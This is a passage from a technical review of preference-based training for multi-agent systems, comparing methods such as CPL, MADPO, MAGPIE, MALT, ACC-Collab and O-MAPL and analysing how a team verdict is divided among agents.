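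CPL and imitation both used the transport distance, but imitating the 32 best rollouts in each scene hardly changed realism. It also raised the probability of the rejected rollouts. According to Tian and Goel, this happened because good and bad rollouts come from the same model and have much in common. CPL raised the probability of preferred rollouts and lowered that of rejected ones. By contrast, in Cho and colleagues' tests with a robot arm, imitating the preferred segments worked better than CPL. The traffic model had already learned to imitate real drivers, so it had little to gain from imitating its own output.

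Tian and Goel also tried using the recorded drive as the preferred example and the model's own rollouts as the rejected ones. Realism fell slightly, to 0.720, and the trained model ranked pairs of rollouts correctly only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent with their own method. The model already gave the recorded drives a much higher probability than the rollouts, and training mainly widened that gap. In a separate test, a network trained to tell recordings from rollouts relied heavily on smoothness. It rated a smooth scene with stuck cars higher than a more human-like scene with slightly jagged paths.

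The choice of features also matters. When the program ranked rollouts only by collisions, realism still rose to 0.724, but it fell to 0.710 with progress alone and to 0.705 with comfort alone. The full set of features overlaps with those in the realism score, which makes it easier for the method to score well. It also means that users of the method must already know roughly what good driving looks like.

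### When there are too few comparisons

Tian and Goel varied the number of comparisons per scene and used KL divergence to measure how far the traffic policy moved from the reference. With one comparison for every two scenes, the policy moved away from the reference and became less realistic than it had been without any comparisons. With more comparisons, the same amount of movement improved realism, although moving too far eventually reduced it again.

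They call this over-optimisation, meaning that the model fits an incomplete signal too closely. It may affect teams in particular because most of the actions in a crowded scene have nothing to do with why one rollout was better, yet every comparison raises or lowers the probability of all of them. If these irrelevant changes are random, they partly cancel over many comparisons, and after 16 the average change is typically a quarter as large as after one. The relevant changes do not cancel because they always go in the same direction.

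*VL-DPO* (2026) applies DPO to a MotionLM baseline for autonomous driving, with up to 11 comparisons per scene from a vision-language model or three from people. When DPO was combined with imitation, the model-made comparisons led to a slightly higher preference score than the human ones (8.16 against 8.01). Without imitation, the model-made comparisons led to a score of only 7.44. The human comparisons may have been noisier as well as fewer, so the difference may not be due to their number.

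### Training on the realism score itself

Later work on traffic has largely gone back to rewards. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) uses the realism score as the reward for reinforcement learning, with a round of imitation before and after. The model has seven million parameters and also treats road users as independent within a step. It scored 0.7858 on the challenge's 2025 leaderboard and ranked first at submission. It started from a stronger base model than Tian and Goel's did, so the two results do not show which form of training is better.

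Ahmadi and colleagues also train on the realism score, but first divide it among the rollouts. The score applies to a set of 32 rollouts, so they remove each rollout in turn and recompute the score. If the remaining 31 score 0.748 and the average over all removals is 0.750, the removed rollout receives the difference, 0.002, as its reward. They object that Tian and Goel's method wastes samples because it generates 64 rollouts per scene and trains on half of them.

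Turning a numerical score like this into comparisons loses information, because a pair records which rollout was nearer to the recording but not by how much. Tian and Goel defend their choice by arguing that it saves computation, since they compute each transport distance once, before training, whereas reinforcement learning would need new distances throughout. The drawback is that all the comparisons come from the reference model and none from the policy as it improves.

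### MADPO and its data

MADPO collects new comparisons as the team learns. Liu and colleagues apply the DPO loss to joint histories $\mathbf{h}$, which contain everything the agents observed and wrote. In place of the probability of a single answer, the loss uses the probability of all the joint actions in a history:

$$\pi_\theta(\mathbf{h}) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t).$$

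If the agents write separately, each update has the form

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma\!\left(-\beta \textstyle\sum_j \Delta_j\right) \nabla_{\theta_i} \Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is agent $i$'s own difference in log-ratios between the two histories. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, as in the experiments, and $\Delta_1 = 3$ and $\Delta_2 = -1$. The first agent already favours its part of the preferred answer, and the second does not. Both updates still have the same weight, $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.45$. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes, so far only in theory, to turn a team's evaluation into signals for individual messages.

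Training proceeds in rounds. In the first round, the team supplies two answers to each task. In later rounds, a second team or model, called the comparator, supplies one of the two. A program, not the comparator, scores the answers, labels the better one as preferred and discards ties. In the main experiments, each round produced 20 pairs. Training used the four pairs whose preferred answers scored highest, along with older pairs at a reduced weight.

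This selection requires knowing how good each winner was, which a comparison doesn't show. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may not be available in practice and suggest using a learned reward model or a hand-made measure instead. Using a learned reward model would make MADPO somewhat less simple.

They test three arrangements:

- The agents write separately, and so do the comparator's agents (decentralised).
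- A single coordinator with all the information writes the joint answer, and the comparator does the same (centralised).
- The agents write separately but learn from comparisons with a centralised comparator (mixed).

The coordinator has roughly as many parameters as the two agents together.

### The four tasks and the judge

Each task has a team of two agents:

| Task | Agents | Division of work | Training tasks | Test tasks |
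|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Qwen3, 1.7B | One short summary, one detailed | 250 | 250 |
| Python code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | One helper function, one main function | 66 | 16 |
| Function calls | Qwen3, 4B | Each makes some of the calls that a request needs | 160 | 40 |
| Travel plans | Qwen3, 4B | One plans transport and lodging, one meals and sights | 60 | 22 |

A fixed formula, the oracle reward, supplied the labels in all four tasks. For code, it includes running the program against tests, and for travel, checking the plan against the budget and the user's wishes. These are reasonable measures of quality, but the one for summaries is not. Half of its three points depend on how much longer the second summary is and how many more distinct words it contains. The rest are for a minimum length, shared vocabulary and transition words. It doesn't check whether the summaries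 are accurate, so a high score shows only that the agents have learned the required format.

The small test sets also add uncertainty. With 16 coding problems and a success rate of about 60 per cent, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Liu and colleagues average over five runs, which reduces the noise from training but not from the choice of problems.

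### MADPO against a reward model

Liu and colleagues compare MADPO with their own two-stage method, MARLHF. MARLHF fits a reward model to the same kind of comparisons, then has the team generate answers in groups of four and reinforces those that the reward model scores above the group's average. The table gives, as percentages, the summary score, the pass rate for code, the share of correct function calls, and the share of travel plans that satisfy common-sense constraints.

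| Task | Untrained team | MADPO, separate agents | Reward model, separate agents | Untrained single model | MADPO, coordinator | Reward model, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 22.9 | 92.9 | 86.3 | 30.3 | 87.4 | 92.0 |
| Code | 50.0 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 56.3 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Function calls | 12.8 | 15.6 | 22.7 | 47.5 | 48.3 | 38.5 |
| Travel plans | 66.2 | 41.5 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 76.4 |

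With separate agents, MADPO did better on summaries and the reward model did better on the other three tasks. The difference on code was about a third of one problem, which is too small to matter. On function calls it was about three tasks out of 40, which could also be chance. On travel plans it was more than six tasks out of 22, and MADPO left the team far worse than it had been before training. None of the MADPO team's plans met all the budget limits and user requirements, compared with 8.3 per cent of the untrained team's and 13.1 per cent of the reward-model team's.

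Liu and colleagues report that MADPO generally does poorly on harder tasks and that its performance on travel collapsed partway through training. They do not establish the cause. Training may have lowered the probability of both answers in a pair, which the DPO loss allows. Travel plans for the same trip share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of the losing plan could easily lower that of the winning one. Plotting the probabilities of winners and losers, as Tian and Goel did, would show whether this happened.

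The function-call task tests coordination most directly. Both agents receive identical instructions, so they must work out who makes which call, a problem much like the matching game. Separate agents reached 43.8 per cent when trained on the true reward with the same reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward-model method. Separate policies can therefore divide the work reasonably well, but neither preference method trained them to do so. An untrained single model reached 47.5 per cent, though it made more than twice as many calls as each separate agent.

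With a coordinator, the reward model did better on summaries and travel, and MADPO did better on code and function calls. Except on summaries, the gains over the untrained single model were modest, and on function calls the reward model did worse than that baseline. Liu and colleagues point out that their best results for code and travel exceed those of every single-agent training method, but the margin in both cases is 0.8 points, less than the difference one test task makes.

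### Fixed and fresh comparisons

The clearest result is about when the comparisons are made. Liu and colleagues compared collecting 80 pairs in advance and keeping the best 16 with collecting 80 pairs over four rounds and keeping the best four from each. The last two rows show the main version, which also collects pairs in rounds but gives older pairs less weight.

| Pairs | Method | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Travel plans |
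|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | MADPO | 87.1 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 46.8 |
| | Reward model | 70.9 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 63.6 |
| Collected in rounds | MADPO | 88.7 | 58.5 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| | Reward model | 76.0 | 59.7 | 14.8 | 69.8 |
| In rounds, older pairs fading | MADPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| | Reward model | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |

With fixed pairs, both methods left the team worse than no training on every task except summaries. MADPO's pass rate for code fell from 50 to 23 per cent. This resembles the harm from too few comparisons in the traffic experiments, although 16 pairs is a far smaller data set than any Tian and Goel used.

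On code, training ended with one agent doing all the work and the other idle, however many fixed pairs the researchers added. They attribute this to the untrained models, which rarely produced answers in which the two functions worked together. Comparing two uncooperative answers gives little information about cooperation. On travel plans, adding pairs improved results up to about 100 pairs, but results declined beyond 120, possibly because good examples made up a smaller share of the data.

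When the team's own answers improve, new comparisons become more useful. This explanation fits code and function calls, where MADPO gained most from collecting pairs in rounds. It also explains the exception, travel planning, where MADPO's plans got worse during training. The later rounds therefore supplied worse examples, and fixed pairs gave the best result of the three.

The researchers found that MADPO worked best when they multiplied the weight of old pairs by 0.2 each round, which leaves 4 per cent of the original weight after two rounds. For the reward model, the best factor was 0.8, which leaves 64 per cent. A reward model benefits from a broad range of good and bad answers because it has to score whatever the team produces next. MADPO trains directly on the answers in the pairs, so old and poor ones are less useful to it.

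### Learning from a stronger comparator

A stronger comparator supplies better answers, which might help. In the first four rows below, the comparator's agents write separately, as the trained agents do. In the last row, one coordinator writes the whole answer. Each cell gives the MADPO result first and the reward model result second.

| Comparator | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Travel plans |
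|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as the agents | 92.9 / 86.3 | 58.8 / 61.0 | 15.6 / 22.7 | 41.5 / 70.5 |
| Twice the size | 61.3 / 66.9 | 49.2 / 48.8 | 3.8 / 18.8 | 43.2 / 56.4 |
| Four times the size | 71.8 / 66.5 | 49.8 / 50.0 | 21.9 / 22.9 | 46.9 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.6 / 70.1 | 65.7 / 63.5 | 22.7 / 21.8 | 47.4 / 71.2 |
| Coordinator, about twice the size | 74.9 / 56.4 | 16.5 / 20.3 | 11.1 / 14.9 | 40.6 / 62.4 |

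Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to small agents being unable to reproduce what larger models do. That probably explains some of the decline, but not the order of the rows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from a different model family and is much stronger than the agents, yet on all four tasks MADPO did better with it than with a comparator twice the agents' size. Tian and Goel's experiment with recorded drives suggests another factor. When the winners and losers come from different sources, a model can learn whatever distinguishes the sources, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

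The results were worst for code when the comparison was with a coordinator. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a gap in information as well as ability. A coordinator can write the main function to fit the helper function exactly, whereas an agent that writes only the main function has to guess what the helper does.

The coordinator is also about twice the size of each agent, which by itself can do harm. The second row helps separate the effect of size from that of the information gap, because its comparators are about the same size but write separately. Compared with that row, the coordinator reduced code pass rates by 33 points for MADPO and 29 for the reward model. On the other tasks the differences go in both directions, and MADPO did better with the coordinator on summaries and function calls. The information gap is therefore a good explanation for the decline on code, where the two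 parts must fit together exactly, but not for the general decline.

The researchers also conclude that the mixed arrangement harms the reward model more than it harms MADPO, because errors in the first stage carry over to the second. The reward model's scores did fall further on three of the tasks. But MADPO's score on travel was already too low to fall much, and its final scores were lower than the reward model's on code, function calls and travel.

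### The case for each method

With separate agents, Liu and colleagues needed 7 hours and 50 gigabytes of graphics memory to train on summaries with MADPO, compared with 15 hours and 75 gigabytes for the reward-model method on the same type of graphics card. For code, MADPO needed 75 gigabytes instead of 180. MADPO also uses no reinforcement learning algorithm, so its performance does not depend on which one is chosen. The reward-model method's performance does, and adding a learned value function lowered it on every task. On travel, one version fell from 70.5 to 14.6 per cent.

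MADPO's advantages are clearest when the desired behaviour is easy to recognise in a few good examples, as with the format of the summaries. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied the answers for comparison, MADPO also matched or beat the reward model on three of four tasks, although both methods scored lower on summaries than they did with a comparator of the same size.

The reward-model method is safer on harder tasks. Both methods had similar numbers of labelled pairs, but the reward-model method also learned from the many unlabelled answers the team generated during training. This could explain its advantage on travel plans, where good examples were scarce.

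Some of MADPO's weakness may come from DPO itself. When Liu and colleagues trained single models on the same tasks, DPO reduced the pass rate for code from 56.3 to 44.2 per cent and for travel from 71.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the version with a reward model raised both. As with the teams, DPO did better on summaries. Having two agents therefore cannot fully explain why MADPO failed on travel, although the decline was about twice as large for the team.

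Nobody seems to have replicated the traffic results or the MADPO results, and there is little evidence on larger teams of language models. Liu and colleagues added a third agent to two of the tasks. On travel plans, MADPO's pass rate rose from 41.5 per cent with two agents to 44.3 with three, which they count as an improvement, but an untrained team of three reached 63.1. On function calls, the third agent raised the untrained team's rate from 12.8 to 17.5 per cent, while MADPO stayed at about 15 and the reward model fell from 22.7 to 18.4. The researchers attribute this partly to the longer context and partly to credit assignment, since three agents instead of two now had to learn from the same number of verdicts.

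## Dividing a verdict on the team among its members

A team gets one verdict for everything its members did. CPL and DPO have no separate step for dividing it among them, so the gradient of the loss determines what each agent learns from the verdict.

### One weight for the whole team

For a factorised policy, each agent contributes its own part $D_i$ to the difference between the two scores in a preference pair. In DPO, this part is $\beta \Delta_i$. The parts add up to the team's margin, $M = \sum_j D_j$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(M)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If each agent has its own network, agent $i$'s parameters affect only $D_i$, so the chain rule gives

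$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L} = -\left(1 - \sigma(M)\right) \nabla_{\theta_i} D_i.$$

The weight $1 - \sigma(M)$ is the probability that the current policies assign to the answer the judge did not choose. As in MADPO's update, it is the same for every agent. Neither factor depends on whether agent $i$ acted well, so training reinforces a poor action in a preferred trajectory with the same weight as the action that led the judge to prefer that trajectory.

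The shared weight can also almost stop an agent from learning. Suppose $D_1 = 5$ and $D_2 = -1$, so the first agent fits the comparison very well and the second gets it wrong. The margin is 4, so the weight is 0.018. If the second agent were alone, its weight would be 0.73, about 40 times as large.

### When contributions add up

Suppose two agents each act once, with $\alpha = 1$. Agent 1's good action is worth 2, agent 2's good action is worth 1, and their bad actions are worth 0. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two agents' log-odds of choosing their good actions. The best policy has $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, so the agents choose their good actions with probabilities 0.88 and 0.73.

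Now suppose the data contain only comparisons of (good, bad) with (bad, good), where agent 1's action comes first. These joint actions are worth 2 and 1, so a judge who follows the regret model prefers (good, bad) 73 per cent of the time. The CPL scores differ by $u - v$, and the loss is lowest whenever $u - v = 1$. The correct values satisfy this equation, but so do $u = 0.5$ and $v = -0.5$, and infinitely many other pairs.

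If both agents start undecided, $u$ ends at 0.5 and $v$ at −0.5, because the shared weight raises $u$ and lowers $v$ at the same rate. Agent 2 then chooses its good action only 38 per cent of the time, less often than before training, because its bad action was in the preferred pair more often than not as a result of agent 1's action.

| Comparisons in the data | What they determine | Agent 1 chooses well | Agent 2 chooses well |
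|---|---|---|---|
| (good, bad) with (bad, good) | $u - v = 1$ | 62% | 38% |
| (good, good) with (bad, bad) | $u + v = 3$ | 82% | 82% |
| Both of these | $u = 2$, $v = 1$ | 88% | 73% |
| All six pairs of joint actions | $u = 2$, $v = 1$ | 88% | 73% |

These figures follow from the loss, assuming the judge answers each question often enough for the errors to average out. When the data include all four joint actions, CPL recovers the two contributions exactly, even though the judge never mentions either agent.

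A unilateral comparison, in which only one agent's action differs, measures that agent's contribution directly. But the third row of the table has no unilateral comparisons and still gives the correct contributions, with about the same precision. With 100 answers to each question, the standard error from that row's two questions is about 0.26 for both contributions, while two unilateral questions give 0.31 for agent 1 and 0.23 for agent 2.

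Separating each agent's contribution in a larger team requires enough independent comparisons. Five agents with ten actions each have 45 unknown log-odds in a given state, nine per agent, so 45 well-chosen comparisons can be enough. But if two agents always act well or badly at the same time, no number of recordings can separate their contributions.

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards in a theoretical comparison of single agents and teams. Su and Wu write the team's reward as an average of one term per agent. When each term depends only on that agent's own part of the answer, the number of samples the team needs depends mainly on its hardest subtask. When the terms also depend on what earlier agents wrote, the difficulties of the subtasks accumulate. Su and Wu assume the reward is already divided among the agents, so their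 result shows how much a correct division helps but not how to find one.

### When they do not

Suppose instead that agent 2's good action adds 1 if agent 1 acts well and subtracts 1 if agent 1 acts badly, as when one robot lifts its end of a table while the other lets go. The four joint actions are now worth 3 for (good, good), 2 for (good, bad), −1 for (bad, good) and 0 for (bad, bad).

When all six comparisons appear equally often, the factorised CPL loss has its minimum at $u = 2.79$ and $v = 0$. Agent 1 then chooses its good action 94 per cent of the time, but agent 2 does so only half the time, compared with 71 per cent in the best joint policy. More answers do not help, because the two comparisons that isolate agent 2's action require $v = 1$ and $v = -1$. A factorised policy has only one $v$, so, as in the matching game, it cannot represent the preferences in the data.

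When the team's advantage is the sum of its members' individual advantages, the right comparisons are therefore enough to assign credit. Otherwise, a fixed value for each member's action cannot represent the team's advantage, because the value of an action depends on what the teammates do.

The feedback can come in three forms, which make different demands on the judge and the data:

| Feedback | What the judge decides | What it assumes |
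|---|---|---|
| Team verdict | Which recording of the whole team is better | The judge can assess everyone at once, and the recordings vary enough to separate contributions |
| Verdict from an agent's own judge | In which recording that agent did better | The judge recognises the agent's effects on its teammates, and the judges' answers can be combined |
| Unilateral comparison | Which of one agent's alternatives is better, with the others held fixed | Someone can recreate the situation, and the teammates will go on behaving much as they do now |

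### A judge for each agent

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) object to team verdicts because people cannot reliably assess large teams with mixed roles. In a team video game, for example, a judge would have to weigh up attackers, defenders and supporters together. The researchers also reject methods that compare teammates' contributions, since it makes little sense to compare agents that do different jobs.

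The MAGPIE method gives each agent its own judge. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a separate reward model to each judge's answers. It then adds up the predicted rewards and trains the team on the total with QMIX, so it keeps the separate reward-learning and reinforcement-learning stages that CPL and DPO avoid. Each reward model takes the whole state and the joint action as input, so it can in principle account for an agent's effects on the others.

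The theory rests on seven assumptions. Three are fairly standard: each judge is consistent, a judge is available for every agent, and a bounded true reward exists for the team. The others carry more weight:

- If one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs, its judge prefers the new behaviour exactly when the team's expected return rises.
- Each judge's preferences follow the sum of a hidden individual reward.
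- The team's reward is a smooth function of these individual rewards.
- When an agent improves by its own judge's standard, its teammates' combined losses are smaller than its gain.

Mu and colleagues first prove that an idealised procedure reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the team's return by changing its policy alone. The procedure goes through the agents in turn and tries every alternative policy for one agent while the others stay fixed. The agent adopts a new policy if its judge prefers the result. Each change raises the team's return, and there are finitely many policies, so the procedure must stop. The proof requires infinitely long segments, and the researchers present the procedure as a concept rather than a practical algorithm.

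A Nash equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. In the earlier game with three conventions, two agents that both stay with the worst one are in equilibrium. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about judges. A judge who can tell whether one agent's change helped the team has already solved the credit problem for that agent, and must also distinguish the effect of that change from luck in the recordings.

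Under a further theorem, for the practical method, a policy that maximises the sum of the learned rewards is a Nash equilibrium for the true reward if the learned rewards match the judges' preferences perfectly. However, the proof treats rewards that match the preferences as numerically equal to the true rewards, and preferences alone may not determine the size of a reward. Suppose a change is worth +2 to agent 1 and −1 to agent 2, so the true total rises by 1. If training makes agent 2's rewards three times too large, the learned total falls by 1 and the team rejects a good change.

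The last of the main theorems allows for errors in the reward models, but assumes that all of them share the same scale. With $n$ agents and an error of at most $\epsilon_r$ per step in each model, no agent can gain more than

$$\epsilon = \frac{2n\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by changing alone. For three agents, an error of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 6, compared with 100 for a steady reward of 1 per step.

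### What the MAGPIE experiments test

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on three standard simulated tasks and a simulated mobile phone production line. In the first standard task, three agents spread out to cover three landmarks. In the second, a speaker that cannot move tells a listener where to go. In the third, two agents must reach different targets with only partial information about them. The production line has three stages, and each agent sets the speed of one.

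MAGPIE performed about as well as QMIX trained on the true rewards, though slightly worse on the landmark task. It also stayed close to QMIX when the landmark task had up to six agents, which is still a small team. Segments of 3 to 20 steps all worked.

MAGPIE also beat two methods that learn from team verdicts, but the comparison favored MAGPIE. The judges were simple scripted rules, and whenever the agents' judges disagreed, the researchers gave the team-verdict methods a random label to simulate an overloaded human. If three judges' answers were unrelated, all three would agree only a quarter of the time, so three quarters of the team labels would be random. The real share was probably lower, since the agents share a goal. The experiment shows that random labels harm these methods, but it doesn't show that people produce such labels.

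Some evidence suggests that large teams are hard to judge. In Tian and Goel's traffic study, people needed 42 seconds to compare scenes with 80 road users. At their speed for a single road user, 80 separate verdicts would take 56 seconds, so judging each road user separately would not save time, but it would provide 80 answers instead of one.

A separate judge may also miss an agent's effects on its teammates. On the production line, a judge that sees only the first stage will favor running it at top speed. If the next stage is full, the extra phones overflow, and the team's penalty for each overflow is twice its reward for a finished phone. Mu and colleagues avoided this by writing broader rules, under which the judge for the first stage also considered the whole line's output and any overflow at the next stage.

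The method is meant to make designing a reward unnecessary, but writing such rules requires much the same knowledge. MAGPIE also includes a penalty for cases where one judge's preferred segment has a lower predicted total for the team. Removing this penalty caused only slight instability late in training, which the researchers attribute to their judges already taking the team into account. The experiments therefore do not show what happens when judges overlook teammates.

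MAGPIE also uses different comparisons in practice than in theory. The idealised procedure changes one agent and holds the others fixed, so the judge does not have to separate that agent's contribution from the rest. The practical method requires this separation because it draws pairs of segments from stored experience, in which every agent's behaviour may differ.

### Comparing one agent's alternatives

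In a unilateral comparison at a single step, only agent $i$'s action differs between the two alternatives. The other agents' log-probabilities cancel, so $D_j = 0$ for every $j \neq i$. The weight then depends only on agent $i$'s margin, and no other agent receives an update.

Unilateral comparisons also help when the team's advantage is not the sum of its members' advantages, provided that the teammates' actions come from their current policies. In the example where the second robot should lift only if the first holds on, suppose agent 1 acts well 94 per cent of the time. The judge then prefers agent 2's good action in 70 per cent of unilateral comparisons, and CPL gives that action a probability of 0.70. The best joint policy gives it 0.71, while training on equal numbers of all six comparisons gave 0.50.

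Over a longer task, teammates react to what an agent does, so changing one agent's action also changes their later actions. Designers of language-model teams deal with this by comparing single messages and estimating how often each one leads to a correct final answer.

For such a message, DPO's derivation applies to one role at a time. The prompt is the agent's context, which is everything it has read before writing, and the reward is the team's chance of success if the agent writes that message and its teammates continue as usual. The normalising term depends only on the context, so it cancels if both messages respond to the same context. If a reviewer's two critiques respond to different drafts, the term does not cancel, and one critique might be preferred just because it followed a better draft.

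### How MALT builds its pairs

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) trains a team of three language models. A generator drafts an answer, a verifier criticises it, and a refiner writes the final version. All three start as copies of the same model with different instructions.

For every training question, the generator writes three drafts. The verifier writes three critiques of each draft, and the refiner writes three final answers for each critique, 27 in total. A program checks these final answers against the known answer. The value of a critique is the share of its three final answers that are correct, and the value of a draft is the share of its nine. A draft or critique counts as good if its value is above 0.5.

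Suppose the three critiques of one draft lead to three, two and no correct answers. The first two critiques count as good and the third as bad, which gives two preference pairs for the verifier. The refiner gets its pairs from the second critique only, because only that one led to both correct and incorrect answers. The draft has a value of 5/9 and counts as good, so it can be paired with a bad draft for the same question.

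With only three answers per critique, these labels are noisy. If one critique leads to success 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the procedure produces a pair about half the time and ranks the worse critique higher in about 23 per cent of those pairs.

Motwani and colleagues first train each model to imitate its good examples, then apply DPO to the verifier and refiner. They left the generator out of the DPO stage in the main experiments because DPO lowered its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 52.25 to 51.25 per cent, probably because the underlying Llama 3.1 8B model had already had similar training. DPO did help the generator when it was a small Qwen model without such training.

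The table gives Llama's percentage accuracy on MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and CSQA (common-sense questions). Every method takes a majority vote over three attempts.

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained single model | 52.50 | 86.75 | 75.75 |
| Untrained team | 53.50 | 87.00 | 79.00 |
| Team trained only to imitate good examples | 53.75 | 86.75 | 76.00 |
| MALT | 57.25 | 90.50 | 81.50 |

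The last two rows best indicate how much the preference pairs add, which is between 3.5 and 5.5 points. The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of 15.66 per cent on MATH, is less informative because it compares MALT's vote with a single answer from an untrained model. Without voting, MALT was roughly level with the untrained team. The researchers also tested on random subsets of the questions, and results typically varied by two or three points between runs.

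The theory assumes that a good message is preferred to a bad one with probability 0.73. In the data it is always preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens. How far the policies move therefore depends on when training stops.

### How ACC-Collab builds its pairs

In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) train an actor, which answers questions, and a critic, which comments on the answers. The two exchange messages for five rounds. In each round, the researchers generate an ordinary message and two guided ones, one with the correct answer in its instructions and one with a wrong answer. They then simulate one more round several times from each message and measure how often the actor answers correctly.

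If guidance towards the correct answer raises this rate by more than a threshold, the guided message becomes the winner and the ordinary one the loser. If guidance towards a wrong answer lowers it enough, the ordinary message wins. This produces useful pairs even on questions the team rarely gets right, where ordinary sampling would yield few good messages. Because guided messages appear as both winners and losers, it is harder for DPO to learn only to distinguish guided messages from ordinary ones.

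After one round of training, ACC-Collab was more accurate than all six rival methods in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although four of those leads were under one percentage point. Its largest lead was on yes-or-no reading questions with Llama-3, where it scored 88.7 per cent and the best rival 81.5. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, ACC-Collab with the small model Gemma-2 scored 51.0 per cent, below the 58 per cent of an untrained debate.

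The actor and the critic both contributed. On the reading questions, a trained actor with an untrained critic reached 86.7 per cent, and a trained critic with an untrained actor reached 83.4 per cent. In the researchers' examples, untrained critics tended to agree with wrong answers, while trained critics objected and gave reasons.

### Why the pairs go stale

The value of a message depends on how teammates respond, so a preference pair can become wrong as they learn. In the table-lifting example, agent 2's good action wins 36 per cent of unilateral comparisons when agent 1 acts well only 20 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent when agent 1 acts well 94 per cent of the time. With pairs collected early in training, agent 2 would learn the wrong action.

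MALT collects all its pairs from the untrained team, then trains the three models separately. This seems to do little harm after one round. Replacing any one trained model with its untrained version lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, so the models worked better with trained teammates even though their data came from untrained ones. Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of data would require repeated rounds of collection and training.

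Estornell and colleagues instead train the critic first, with the actor fixed, and then train the actor to respond to the new critic. The actor's pairs are then up to date, but the critic's pairs still reflect the old actor. A second round should correct this, but accuracy fell in six of the 15 combinations and rose in the other nine. The researchers therefore use a separate set of questions to decide whether to continue. Overfitting might explain the declines, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. Stale pairs cannot explain them, since the second round used newer ones.

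### What such comparisons cost

MALT's procedure requires about 200,000 final answers for the 7,500 training questions in MATH. MALT reports between 2,000 and 6,000 pairs per model on each benchmark. The number of answers also grows quickly with the number of roles. Five agents in sequence, with three messages at each step, would produce 243 final answers per question. That is practical when a program can check the answers, but hardly when people have to.

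Methods that use rewards also need extra work to divide credit. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write out its reasoning and another to give the final answer. It also has the second model answer alone, and credits the first with the difference in score. This takes extra runs and checks but measures only the first agent's contribution, because removing the second would leave no answer to score. For a team of five, removing each agent in turn would take up to five extra runs, while testing every subset would take 32 runs in total.

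The extra runs brought modest gains. On 500 mathematics problems, counterfactual credit beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points across four models. Results on other tests were mixed. With a different training algorithm, one model scored 84.4 per cent on the same 500 problems using counterfactual credit and 87.0 per cent using the shared reward. Li and colleagues note that they did not give the methods equal computation, so using the same computation for additional training with the shared reward might have closed the gap.

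Comparing two robot team actions that differ in only one agent's action requires a simulator that can return to the same state and replay it with that action changed. Existing recordings rarely contain such pairs. If five agents each choose at random among ten actions, only about one in 2,200 pairs of joint actions from the same state differs in exactly one agent's action. Researchers who have only recordings must therefore usually infer each agent's share of the verdict from verdicts on the whole team.

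## O-MAPL: learning the team's value function from preferences

Verdicts on a whole team can also train a value function for the team. If this function is built from one function per agent, fitting it to the verdicts also estimates each agent's contribution. Bui and colleagues took this approach in O-MAPL, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. O-MAPL extends inverse preference learning (IPL), a single-agent method that trains the action value $Q$ on comparisons without a separate reward model.

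### The reward that a value function implies

Reinforcement learning usually starts from the reward and works out the action value with the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and "soft" means that $V$ includes the bonus for randomness or the penalty for departing from a reference policy. IPL runs the equation backwards and treats the reward as something that $Q$ implies:

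$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right].$$

*Inverse Preference Learning* proves that, for a fixed policy, every $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward function. The second equation, written for all states and actions at once, is $r = (I - \gamma P)Q$, where $P$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, this has the unique solution $Q = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots$, the discounted sum of future rewards. A separate reward model would therefore add no information to $Q$. IPL sums $r_Q$ over each segment, puts the sums into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts $Q$ until the formula predicts the judge's answers.

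IPL thus keeps the partial-return model, which CPL gave up. Take the robot that stands five steps from a door and receives −1 per step. Without discounting, a step towards the door has an action value of −5 and leads to a state worth −4, so the implied reward is −1. A step away has an action value of −7 and leads to a state worth −6, so the implied reward is −1 again. CPL would score the two steps by their optimal advantages, 0 and −2. The two scores are related by

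$$r_Q(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right].$$

CPL needs only the first term, which it computes from the policy's log-probabilities. IPL also needs the state values, so it trains a second function, $V$, alongside $Q$. But training $V$ requires no labels, so IPL can also use recordings that nobody has compared.

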